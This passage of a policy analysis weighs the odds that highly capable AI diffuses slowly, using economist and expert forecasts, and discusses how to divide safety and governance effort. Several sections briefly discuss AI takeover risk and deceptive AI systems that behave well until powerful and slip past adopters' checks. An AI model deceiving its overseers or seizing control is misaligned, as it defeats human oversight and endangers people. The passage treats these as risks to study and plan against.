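Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts of US economic growth. Economists' median forecast was 2.5 percent a year for both 2025–29 and 2045–49 when they allowed for all three scenarios. In the rapid scenario, they expected 3.5 percent a year in 2045–49, with an 80 percent interval from 1.0 to 7.0. AI experts expected 5.3 percent, with an interval from 2.3 to 9.3.

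We can use the interval to estimate the chance that growth stays at or below 4 percent. One simple way is to join two half-normal curves (halves of bell curves) at the median, with half of the probability on each side. Each curve is stretched so that a tenth of the total probability lies beyond its end of the interval. In a bell curve, that point is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre.

For economists, the upper curve has a standard deviation of (7.0 − 3.5) / 1.28 = 2.73 points. The 4 percent threshold is 0.5 points, or 0.18 standard deviations, above the median, and 57 percent of a bell curve lies below it. For AI experts, the threshold is below the median, so the lower curve applies. Its standard deviation is (5.3 − 2.3) / 1.28 = 2.34 points, which puts the threshold 0.56 standard deviations below the median, with 29 percent of the curve below it.

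The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, so the ten-year test would run from 2031 to 2040. The survey's forecasts are for 2025–29 and 2045–49, which fall before and after that decade. The last column below gives an estimate for the missing decade, based on a straight line between the two forecasts. Karger and colleagues use a similar line to project the size of the economy.

| Group | Growth in 2045–49, rapid scenario: median (80% interval) | Chance of 3% or less | Chance of 4% or less | Chance of 10% or less | Chance of 4% or less in 2031–40 |
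|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) | 40% | 57% | 99% | 61% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) | 33% | 50% | 99% | 53% |
| The public | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) | 17% | 37% | over 99% | 52% |
| AI experts | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) | 16% | 29% | 93% | 41% |

The straight line probably makes slow diffusion look a little too likely, because it starts from years in which firms did not yet have the AI. The figures for 2045–49 probably make it look a little too unlikely, because by then firms would have had 15 years or more to reorganise. Both could mislead if growth surged in the 2030s and then faded, as it did after the computer boom.

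Robots matter more, because highly capable AI does not have to include them and growth would be slower without them. The moderate scenario has weaker robots than the rapid scenario but also weaker cognitive abilities, so growth with highly capable AI but without good robots should fall between the two. AI experts' median growth forecast for 2045–49 in the moderate scenario is exactly 4.0 percent, which implies a 50 percent chance of slow diffusion. Economists' median is 2.8 percent, which implies a chance of about 73 percent if their uncertainty in this scenario is about as wide as in their overall forecast.

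Other features of the survey push the estimate the other way, toward slow diffusion. Respondents saw charts of past growth while they answered, and Karger and colleagues suspect that this tied some forecasts too closely to history. They also told respondents to enter −100 percent if economic activity ceased, so the conversion counts a catastrophe as slow growth. The interval combines each group's typical answers, which hides how much individuals disagree. For 2045–49, a quarter of AI experts gave a best guess of 10 percent or more, and another quarter gave 3.1 percent or less. Pooling the economists' individual distributions instead raises the upper end of their interval to 8.4 percent. With the same median, that would lower their chance of slow diffusion only from 57 to 55 percent.

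A later survey of the larger panel suggests similar odds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters expected rapid progress to double growth in advanced economies. If growth starts at 2 percent, doubling it would just reach the 4 percent threshold.

Economists' typical rapid scenario would also bring large changes, even though it counts as slow diffusion. They expect output per hour to grow by 4.0 percent a year in 2045–49, faster than in the boom of 1995 to 2004. Total output grows more slowly than output per hour because fewer people work. The share of adults in the labour force falls from about 62 to 55 percent by 2050, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the decline, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

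### Why economists disagree

Economists who expected modest growth most often argued that general purpose technologies take decades to raise productivity, and many cited electricity, cars and personal computers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, they also pointed to ageing, trade wars, and the time needed to build power plants and data centres. Respondents who expected the fastest growth tended to expect AI to bring major scientific breakthroughs before 2030.

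Karger and colleagues then tested Cunningham's 2025 claim that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. They found that about 80 percent of the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2045–49 came from each economist's own uncertainty. Another 19.4 percent came from disagreement over growth within a given scenario, and 0.3 percent from disagreement over how likely the scenarios were.

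The last figure is tiny partly because economists expect AI's abilities to make only a modest difference to growth. Their probabilities for the rapid scenario typically differ by about 10 percentage points, and the scenario raises their growth forecasts by a little over one point. Disagreement about capability therefore moves expected growth by only about 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12 points. The square of that is 0.014, which is 0.3 percent of the total variance of 4.7. The same disagreement about capability would matter far more to someone who expected the rapid scenario to bring growth of 30 percent. Cunningham could therefore be right about the debate between economists and people who expect explosive growth, even if most economists disagree with one another mainly about effects.

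The method also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of the two is more likely as disagreement about effects. Two economists may also picture different AI systems when they read the same scenario. Karger and colleagues accept this possibility but think it had little influence, because respondents interpreted the scenarios similarly in their written explanations.

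News about what AI can do should therefore barely change most economists' growth forecasts. The two panels are consistent with this. The median economist gave the rapid scenario twice as much probability in the February panel as in the other, but the median forecast for growth in 2025–29 was 2.5 percent in both.

### Updating on weak productivity

AI has had little visible effect on national productivity so far. We would expect this if diffusion is slow, but also, for the most part, if diffusion is fast and productivity dips at first. This evidence can shift the odds only to the extent that it is more likely in one case than in the other.

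Suppose weak aggregate productivity at this stage has a probability of 0.95 if AI is on a slow path and 0.75 if it is on a fast one. A forecaster who begins with even odds should then calculate

chance of slow diffusion = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.56

Three years of disappointing productivity statistics raise the estimated probability of slow diffusion by six points. If the chance of seeing weak productivity on the fast path were 0.9, the estimate would rise only to 51 percent, and if it were 0.5, to 66 percent. The weak figures would not be decisive even for someone who gave a fast path an even chance of showing up in the statistics by now.

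The share of work hours that AI saves deserves more attention than quarterly productivity because it would be more informative. Suppose, as a guess, that this share has a 50 percent chance of reaching 4 percent by late 2027 if diffusion is fast and a 20 percent chance if it is slow. If we start with a 50 percent probability of slow diffusion, reaching 4 percent would lower it to 29 percent, and missing it would raise it to 62 percent.

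The starting odds matter more than the update. A forecaster relying only on history might count two independent precedents, electricity and computers, neither of which brought a decade of growth above 4 percent after it became cheap. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives fast diffusion a 25 percent chance and slow diffusion 75 percent. Updating on weak productivity raises the chance of slow diffusion only to 79 percent. That is probably too high, because the rule treats AI as another case of the same kind, although neither electricity nor computers could do most cognitive work.

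Updating the survey's 57 percent on the history and the weak productivity figures would count that evidence twice. The economists already knew that productivity was weak when they answered, and many based their forecasts on the same history.

Economists' forecasts of AI use are easier to check. They expected generative AI to assist with 10.1 percent of work hours at the start of 2030, up from an estimated 3.35 percent in late 2024. Steady growth between those figures would put the share in August 2026 at 4.9 percent if growth is proportional, or 5.6 percent if it is linear. The share in Harvard's tracker was 5.3 percent, although the tracker may calculate it slightly differently. In the rapid scenario, economists expected 24.2 percent at the start of 2030, and steady growth to that figure would already have reached at least 6.5 percent.

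According to Todd, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that level by July. So far, economists have been about right on hours of use, while superforecasters have been too cautious about how much customers would pay.

### Even odds of explosive growth

The most prominent opposing estimate appears to contradict the survey. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. Erdil and Besiroglu count growth of 30 percent a year as explosive, and no group in the survey forecast anything close to that.

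Much of the conflict arises because the estimates answer different questions. A growth rate of 15 percent would imply fast diffusion but would not be explosive. An explosion in 2080, after decades of ordinary growth, could be consistent with slow diffusion when the AI first arrived. And AI that broadly substitutes for labour can do physical work, while highly capable AI may not be able to.

Converting the estimate therefore requires an assumption about when an explosion would happen. If the AI arrived in 2035 and an explosion were equally likely in each year from then until 2100, only about 8 of the 50 percentage points would fall within the first ten years. But Erdil and Besiroglu argue that investment in AI workers and machines would quickly generate more investment, which suggests that an explosion would probably come early if it came at all.

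If 40 of the 50 points fall within ten years, and half of the remaining 60 points go to growth between 4 and 30 percent, slow diffusion gets 30 percent. If 25 points fall within ten years, and two thirds of the remaining 75 go to slow diffusion, it gets 50 percent. The economists' 61 percent for 2031–40 is above both figures, and the AI experts' 41 percent is between them.

### How far the answer moves

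The table shows how the chance of slow diffusion, given highly capable AI, changes with each choice while the others stay fixed.

| What changes | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth threshold, using economists' forecasts for 2045–49 | 40% (3% threshold) | 99% (10% threshold) |
| Years covered, using AI experts' forecasts | 29% (2045–49) | 41% (2031–40) |
| What the AI can do, using AI experts' forecasts for 2045–49 | 29% (rapid scenario) | 50% (moderate scenario) |
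| Starting odds, after updating on weak productivity | 56% (even odds) | 79% (two precedents) |
| Whom to trust on growth in 2031–40 | 41% (AI experts) | 61% (economists) |
| Timing of explosive growth, using Erdil and Besiroglu's odds | 30% (mostly early) | 50% (often late) |

The growth threshold moves the answer most, so anyone who quotes a probability of slow diffusion should state the threshold with it.

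With the threshold at 4 percent, the simple average of the probabilities that economists, superforecasters and AI experts give to slow diffusion in 2031–40 is 52 percent. The absence of robots from the definition and the slow spread of electricity and computers are reasons to raise this estimate. But the charts' effect on respondents is a reason to lower it, as is the chance that AI will remove the delays that held back earlier technologies. These considerations are hard to weigh precisely but seem about equally strong, so the odds are roughly even, and anything from 30 to 70 percent is reasonable.

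The calculation also needs the chance of arrival, on which forecasters differ even more. The AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, while economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance by the end of 2030. The table combines different estimates of the chance of arrival with the survey's odds for 2031–40.

| View | Highly capable AI by end of 2030 | Slow diffusion, given that AI | Slow diffusion world | Fast diffusion world |
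|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists in the survey | 14% | 61% | 9% | 5% |
| The same, with the slow scenario ruled out | 23% | 61% | 14% | 9% |
| A believer in early arrival who trusts AI experts on growth | 60% | 41% | 25% | 35% |

Multiplying the two numbers assumes that the chance of slow diffusion does not depend on when highly capable AI arrives, which may be wrong. If it arrived in 2028, firms would have had little time to practise on weaker systems, which would make slow diffusion more likely. But such an early arrival would probably mean that AI was already speeding up its own development, in which case much stronger systems could follow within the ten years and raise growth.

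If highly capable AI exists, the believer in early arrival thinks slow diffusion is less likely than economists do. But this person's probability that a slow diffusion world begins by 2030 is nearly three times the economists', because the economists' doubt is mostly about whether the AI will arrive by then.

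## Why the most likely world need not get the most effort

The odds of slow diffusion are roughly even, but that is not enough to decide how to divide money and staff between slow and fast diffusion worlds. The division also depends on leverage, which is how much one more unit of work would improve the outcome if a particular world is the real one. A fire brigade trains for fires even if most of its calls are false alarms, because training makes no difference to a false alarm. A world's planning weight is the share of effort to aim at it, which is proportional to its probability times its leverage.

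### Probability times leverage

Suppose a slow diffusion world has a 60 percent probability and a fast one 40 percent, and work counts three times as much in the fast world. The slow world scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and the fast world scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. If effort is split in proportion to these scores, the fast world should get 1.2 / 1.8, or two thirds, although it is less likely. The split is even when work counts 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as much in the fast world, and below that multiple the slow world should get more than half.

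The table gives the share of effort to aim at the fast world for other odds and multiples.

| Probability of slow diffusion | Work counts half as much in the fast world | Equally | 1.5 times as much | 3 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 70% | 78% | 88% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 60% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 67% |
| 70% | 18% | 30% | 39% | 56% |

A guess about leverage can matter as much as the forecast. With even odds, raising the fast world's leverage from half the slow world's to three times the slow world's increases the fast world's share from 33 to 75 percent. With leverage fixed at three times the slow world's, raising the probability of slow diffusion from 30 to 70 percent lowers that share only from 88 to 56 percent.

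Dividing the effort makes sense only because returns diminish. If the thousandth project were as useful as the first, everyone should work on the fast world in the example, which scores 1.2 to the slow world's 0.6. People usually take the best projects first, so later ones achieve less. Splitting the effort in proportion to the scores is exactly right if every doubling of the work in a world brings the same benefit. If the benefit grows with the square root of the work, returns diminish more slowly, and the best ratio of effort is the square of the ratio of scores. The two-to-one split then becomes four to one, and the fast world gets 80 percent of the effort.

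The shares also apply to the whole field, including people already working in it. In a field of 300 people, a two-thirds share for the fast world means 200 people on that world and 100 on the slow one. If 240 people already work on the fast world and 30 on the slow one, all 30 newcomers should choose the slow world, even though it has the smaller planning weight.

### When work helps in both worlds

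Much of the work aimed at one world would also be useful in the other. Let x be the share of effort aimed at the fast world, t the fraction of that work's usefulness that survives in the slow world, and s the fraction of slow-world work that survives in the fast one. With the 60–40 odds and the multiple of three, the best x is the one that maximises

1.2 × log(x + s(1 − x)) + 0.6 × log((1 − x) + tx)

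| Fast-world work useful in the slow world (t) | Slow-world work useful in the fast world (s) | Best share aimed at the fast world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67% |
| 25% | 0 | 89% |
| 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 25% | 25% | 78% |
| 0 | 25% | 56% |
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| −50% | 0 | 44% |

If half of the slow-world work is also useful in the fast world, only a third of the effort should aim at the fast world. The fast world still gets the equivalent of two thirds of the effort, because half of the other two thirds also counts there. Sorting projects by the world they target is therefore a poor way to judge how well the field has prepared for each world.

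In a reply to *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay by Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks that work for an early arrival of powerful AI carries over well to a late one, but that work for a late arrival carries over less well to an early one. Something similar seems plausible for diffusion. An unemployment scheme that could handle a sudden wave of job losses could also handle a slow one, while a retraining programme that needs fifteen years would help few people if the jobs disappeared in three. If so, the top rows of the table are the better guide.

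The last row covers work for one world that does harm in the other. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. If each unit of fast-world work cancelled half a unit of slow-world work, the fast world's share would fall from 67 to 44 percent. This objection applies to heavy restrictions on who may build or hold AI, but much less to testing models for dangerous abilities.

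### What carries over from the debate on timelines

Most arguments about leverage are about timelines, which are forecasts of when highly capable AI will arrive. Diffusion speed concerns the years after that, so those arguments may not apply to it.

One argument for focusing on early arrival is neglectedness. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each of them will have made more difference. This argument does not directly apply to diffusion speed, because the same people are at work until highly capable AI arrives, whether diffusion later proves slow or fast. But deadlines still favor preparing for fast diffusion first. Suppose highly capable AI is five years away, and a field of constant size spends all five years preparing for fast diffusion. If diffusion then takes ten years, the field can use that time to work on the problems of slow diffusion. If the field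 instead prepares for slow diffusion and diffusion proves fast, it cannot make up the five lost years. The exception is work for slow diffusion that has to start early, such as building an institution that takes fifteen years to mature.

Early arrival also looks riskier, because AI would probably then improve faster and leave people less time to respond. But this risk depends on how fast AI improves, and an AI company could lose control of its systems even if the economy changed slowly. The same argument applies to fast diffusion only for harms that need wide adoption, such as mass job loss. Narayanan and Kapoor also separate these questions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their argument about jobs depends on the speed of diffusion, but on misuse they argue that spreading defences across society is better than limiting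 who can obtain AI, which relies on a single chokepoint.

Another argument for planning around the early arrival of advanced AI is that the targets are clearer, because the leading companies, the main technologies and perhaps even the president would be the same as now. Applied to diffusion, the same reasoning favours planning for the slow world, because hospitals, courts and tax offices would still work much as they do today. A plan written for them now would probably still fit, whereas it probably would not in an economy that doubles every few years.

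On the other hand, if highly capable AI arrives later, the people who work on AI risk have more time to gather resources. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism movement, which funds and staffs much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by between 2 and 6, and eighteen more years by between 6 and 55. Resources could also grow during a decade of slow diffusion, but they would help only with decisions that were still open. Those might include pensions and labour law, but not how the first highly capable systems were trained.

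Slow diffusion would also have an advantage that late arrival does not guarantee, because highly capable AI would already exist. A safety organisation could use thousands of AI workers while larger institutions were still debating liability, provided that AI had not already advanced too far for people to control. Funders could then achieve much more with their money, because they often struggle to find enough qualified people.

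More time also brings better understanding of AI risks. Researchers have analysed some important ones in depth only in the last few years, such as the gradual loss of human influence. In a slow diffusion world, they could watch capable AI at work in thousands of firms before most institutions depended on it. They would learn a lot about gradual harms this way, but little about AI systems that stay inside the companies that built them.

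### The value of the future that is saved

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds a factor that the debate tends to neglect. Preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, achieves more if the future without one is better, so its benefit is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of that future. Work to improve that future pays off only if no takeover happens, so its benefit is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

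Two researchers, Mia and Will, estimated how valuable the future would be if the world avoids a takeover and AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in reaching a near-best future, and that any one of four kinds of failure would prevent this. Each probability in the table is conditional on the world having avoided a takeover and the failures in the rows above. The last row is the product of these probabilities.

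| Chance of | 2027 (Mia / Will) | 2035 (Mia / Will) | 2045 (Mia / Will) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
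| All four | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

For arrival in 2027, Mia gave China a 10 percent chance of a decisive lead over every other country and the United States an 85 percent chance. Mia thought a Chinese lead had about a 50 percent chance of leaving a tiny group in control, against 22 percent for an American one. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22 = 0.24, which leaves a 76 percent chance of avoiding that outcome. That chance is highest for arrival in 2035, because a later arrival lowers the risk of an American coup but makes a Chinese lead more likely.

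Forethought estimates that the future is worth 30 to 50 percent more if arrival is in 2035 than if it is in 2027, and 55 to 90 percent more than if it is in 2045. The 90 percent figure should be about 75 percent, because Forethought gives Mia's product for 2045 as 0.14 when the factors multiply to 0.16. Leaving aside how likely each date is, someone trying to prevent a takeover should therefore aim at 2027 rather than 2035 only if they could reduce the risk 30 to 50 percent more by doing so. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now probably could. It is less convinced about funders, because tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well in so short a time. For work on improving the future after a takeover has been avoided, it tentatively favours arrival more than ten years away.

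The estimates are rough. Mia's value for 2027 is nearly five times Will's, mostly because they disagree about whether the people in power will have good values. That disagreement largely cancels when each compares one date with another, so their ratios are close. But Mia calls the figures in three of the four rows guesses, and Will is particularly unsure about the row on moral reflection and bargaining. Forethought says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first.

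These ratios compare arrival dates, not diffusion speeds. According to Forethought, 2027 scores below 2035 mainly because extreme concentration of power is more likely, and 2045 scores below 2035 mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would have more influence. The same multiplication can be applied to diffusion speed. Suppose a programme would relieve the same amount of hardship from job losses in either world, and the chance of a takeover is 10 percent in the slow world and 30 percent in the fast one. The programme's leverage is then about 1.3 times as high in the slow world (0.9 / 0.7), because people are more likely to be around to benefit.

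### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord argues that nobody should plan around a single arrival date. In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, he gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of scientific progress. His 80 percent interval runs from about three years to more than a hundred. He says this uncertainty doesn't justify a minister choosing whichever date is convenient. If some experts think a volcano may erupt within a year and others say ten, the town needs an evacuation plan now and should also start building barriers to divert the lava.

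A broad distribution makes slow projects look better than many people assume. Ord expects a book to need about five years to have an effect and gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving first, so the book keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. Even a project that loses half its value this way is worth choosing if it would otherwise achieve ten times as much as the alternative. Ord thinks people give too much weight to how foolish they would feel if AI made years of work pointless, and too little to what the work would probably achieve.

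Ord expects governments to prepare too little for early arrival, and people who already worry about AI to prepare too little for late arrival. Both groups can be wrong at once, because the portfolio that needs balancing is the whole community's work across time frames. Individuals can each specialise in one time frame, as long as each plausible one has someone working on it.

Greenblatt accepted much of this but still thought most people should focus on early arrival, partly because it seemed likely. Greenblatt gave a 25 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50 percent chance within five. With those odds, Ord's book would keep at most half its value. The counterargument Greenblatt found most persuasive was that much of the work should aim to improve the future rather than ensure survival, and that such work has more leverage if AI arrives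 late. Another reader thought Ord's range was too wide. A third objected that AI companies use the possibility of early arrival to justify pushing ahead.

Ord's portfolio argument applies to diffusion speed with little change, since experts disagree about it at least as widely. One reason for the uncertainty, according to Ord, is that a superintelligent system might begin like a brilliant graduate, who would still need experience before running a company. Ord thinks this delay could last from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Some of it would come before the ten-year test starts, because a system that cannot yet do most experienced workers' jobs is not highly capable AI as defined here. The rest of the delay would make slow diffusion more likely.

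### Plans that change with the evidence

Planners can also reduce the harm from a wrong guess by keeping their plans flexible. Sarma and colleagues examine the popular shortcut of preparing for early AI because too little preparation does more harm than too much. They warn that it can justify almost any spending, since someone can always point to a possible catastrophe. Overpreparing does harm that is harder to see, such as rules that only large companies can afford to follow and research that nobody carries out.

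Sarma and colleagues therefore separate policies that are useful on any timeline from those that depend on one. Governments need technical experts, good tests for AI systems and ways to track progress whatever happens. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if AI arrives early, and waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes sense only if it arrives late. For policies that depend on a forecast, they recommend deciding in advance which observations should prompt a reassessment. They suggest watching for AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, or systems that do more than half of AI research.

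Different policies should respond to different evidence. Security measures should respond to what a model can do, even before anyone sells it, so many of them need no forecast of diffusion. A model that can help design a pathogen calls for the same precautions whether economic output later grows by 2 percent a year or by 10. Help for workers can respond to layoffs and wages, once there is a system for paying it.

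Sarma and colleagues advise against trip wires that set off a policy response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests that were meant to last for years, and policy changed little each time. Officials cannot easily specify a threshold in advance, and people dispute what it means when AI crosses it. Crossing a threshold should therefore start a review and leave the response open.

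Organisations can recalculate their planning weights at such a review. With even odds and a multiple of 1.5, 60 percent of effort goes to the fast world. In the earlier example, if AI saved 4 percent of work hours by late 2027, the probability of slow diffusion would fall from 50 to 29 percent, and the fast world's share of effort would rise to 79 percent. If AI missed that mark, the probability of slow diffusion would rise to 62 percent and the fast world's share would fall to 48 percent. Organisations that expect to move a fifth of their effort within a year or so have good reason to avoid commitments they cannot reverse.

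### Where planning weights mislead

Nobody has measured leverage in either world, and averaging guesses about the ratio of one world's leverage to the other's can favour one world for no good reason. Suppose someone thinks work is equally likely to count three times as much in the fast world as in the slow one, or a third as much. The average of 3 and 1/3 is 1.67, which seems to favour the fast world. But the ratio of slow to fast also averages 1.67, which seems to favour the slow world. To avoid this, one can estimate leverage in each world separately, in a common unit such as percentage points off the risk of catastrophe, and average the estimates for each world before comparing them.

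Leverage also varies within each world. Someone who pictures slow diffusion as a calm decade may give it a leverage of 0.5, against 3 for fast diffusion. If slow diffusion has a 60 percent probability and fast diffusion 40 percent, the fast world then gets 80 percent of the effort. But suppose half of the slow diffusion probability belongs to futures where AI companies make rapid and dangerous progress out of sight, with a leverage of 4. Average leverage in the slow world is then 2.25, its score is 0.6 × 2.25 = 1.35, and the fast world's share falls to 47 percent. These less typical futures supply nearly all of the slow world's score, so planning for a typical slow future would miss most of what matters.

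The method treats the odds as fixed, although some work changes them. Strict liability rules would make slow diffusion more likely, and a programme to help hospitals adopt AI would make it less likely. Planning weights leave out the benefit or harm of moving the world from one path to the other.

People also differ in what they do well. If the next unit of work is worth twice as much in the fast world, a labour lawyer who is four times as productive on slow-world problems should still work on those, while a security engineer with the opposite skills should work on fast-world problems. Neither needs to divide their time in proportion to the planning weights. The risk is that everyone finds a reason to keep doing what they already do. Funders can notice this more easily than individuals because they can count how many people work on each world, and they can pay newcomers to fill the gap.

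## Which safety and governance work pays off when diffusion is slow

Planning weights divide effort between slow and fast diffusion worlds, but which projects funders should choose still depends heavily on each project's deadline. Researchers have to finish some work before an AI company's systems can do something dangerous, even if nobody outside the company uses them. Governments have to finish other work before most employers, hospitals and courts rely on AI. Slow diffusion gives more time for the second kind of work but not for the first.

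### Alignment, security and testing

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has an unknown lead time because nobody knows how hard the problem is. In a slow diffusion world, careful adopters would do some of the checking. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable at less important ones. If a robot told to get paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before it ran a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception, in which a system behaves well only until it has enough power, as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to look for signs of deception.

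These checks miss systems that an AI company uses only for its own research, and a deceptive system would do well in early trials. So if capability advances quickly, alignment research is about as urgent under slow diffusion as under fast diffusion.

Security at AI companies mainly protects model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. A company can tighten access within months, but building defenses that can keep out a foreign intelligence service probably takes years. Theft matters less once others can build a model that is as good. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that companies were soon using Chinese open-weight models with abilities like those of Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking skill. Good security, like restricted access, may therefore give defenders only a few extra months.

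Developers can test a model for dangerous abilities within weeks, but building a regulator that can check their results takes a year or more. Testing and incident reporting are especially valuable if capability advances quickly and diffusion is slow, because the public would learn little about the strongest systems from everyday use. Incident reporting also helps under fast diffusion, when one hospital can warn thousands of others. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told the US Senate in September that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose. They asked for mandatory independent audits and for more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally.

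### How long rules take to start

Three US bills show how slowly regulation can arrive. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main requirement | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
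| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Tests, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a model's release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government safety standards, and liability for unintended harm to third parties | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary halt a dangerous model almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, those measures would start around the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so the measures could come too late for the period the group fears most. If highly capable AI arrived in 2030 instead, the rules would have been in force for a year or more, and a decade of slow diffusion would give Congress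 time to revise them.

Passing a law also takes time. Members of both parties proposed the original FRONTIER Act on July 23 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline on November 19 and were still asking experts for comments on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Once a law passes, officials have to implement it. California passed its frontier AI transparency law in 2025, and a year later Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) was still discussing the choices the state faced in implementing it.

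Governments can act faster through the executive branch. In early December 2026, the White House's SI Force ("SI" is the administration's term for AI) gave leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A later administration could drop such a demand more easily than it could repeal a law.

The stage at which a rule applies matters as much as its start date. The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing a model, but the company could already have used that model in its own research for months. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use too. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. This difference would matter most if capability advanced quickly while diffusion was slow.

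### Liability, jobs and training

Courts and agencies may need two to ten years to settle who is liable for AI's mistakes, because they work through cases and industries one at a time. This approach works better under slow diffusion, since cases would arrive gradually. Under fast diffusion, thousands of firms could adopt a system before the first ruling on it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge other limits of liability. Victims may struggle to prove what caused the harm, and fear of lawsuits can deter useful products.

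Clear rules can also speed adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2000 US law that made electronic signatures valid, which helped online commerce. They also cite the 2016 drone rules, after which the number of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly. They warn against rules that label a whole field, such as insurance, as high-risk. An insurer might use AI to decide claims or to read scanned forms, and the two uses need different safeguards.

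Labour policy also takes years to build, though slow diffusion leaves more time to adjust it. Unemployment schemes that pay out automatically suit both fast and slow diffusion. They are a better investment than retraining for particular occupations, because planners cannot know ten years ahead which occupations will need workers.

A short fellowship trains someone in a few months, while a doctorate takes about five years. Someone who starts a doctorate in 2027 would finish in 2032. If highly capable AI arrived in 2030 and diffusion was slow, eight years of the ten-year window would remain. Under fast diffusion, many of the important decisions would already have been made. By 2032 AI might be doing much of the technical research, so training inspectors, judges and civil servants may be a safer investment, because people are likely to want humans to make the decisions in those jobs for longer.

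### Defence against cyber and biological attack

Slow adoption of defences can waste most of a head start in cybersecurity. Suppose defenders get a new model six months before attackers have one as good, which is roughly how far open-weight models currently lag. If defenders fix half of their remaining weaknesses every two months, 12.5 percent remain when the attackers catch up. If fixing half takes a year, 71 percent remain.

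Funders can therefore do a lot of good by helping hospitals, utilities and small firms fix their systems faster. A US executive order directs the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and decides which to fix first. Such a body could start work within months, although the organisations with the weakest defences would probably need money and staff as well as advice.

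Some biological defences, such as laboratories and vaccine factories, take years to build, but governments can require checks on orders for dangerous materials much sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that information about biological weapons is already widely available online, so defences against existing bioterrorism will also work against AI-assisted attacks. People who think AI adds greatly to the danger would fund many of the same measures, only sooner. These measures would also help against natural pandemics, so they are worth having even if AI progress stalls.

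### Narayanan and Kapoor's advice

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should make resilience their main strategy for catastrophic risks. They take the term from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who define it as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A resilient society prepares in advance to limit the damage from a disaster.

They expect three of their four groups of proposals to help whatever happens to AI. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds the ability to respond, for example through research on risks and technical expertise in government. The third provides practical defences, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection and help for defenders to adopt AI.

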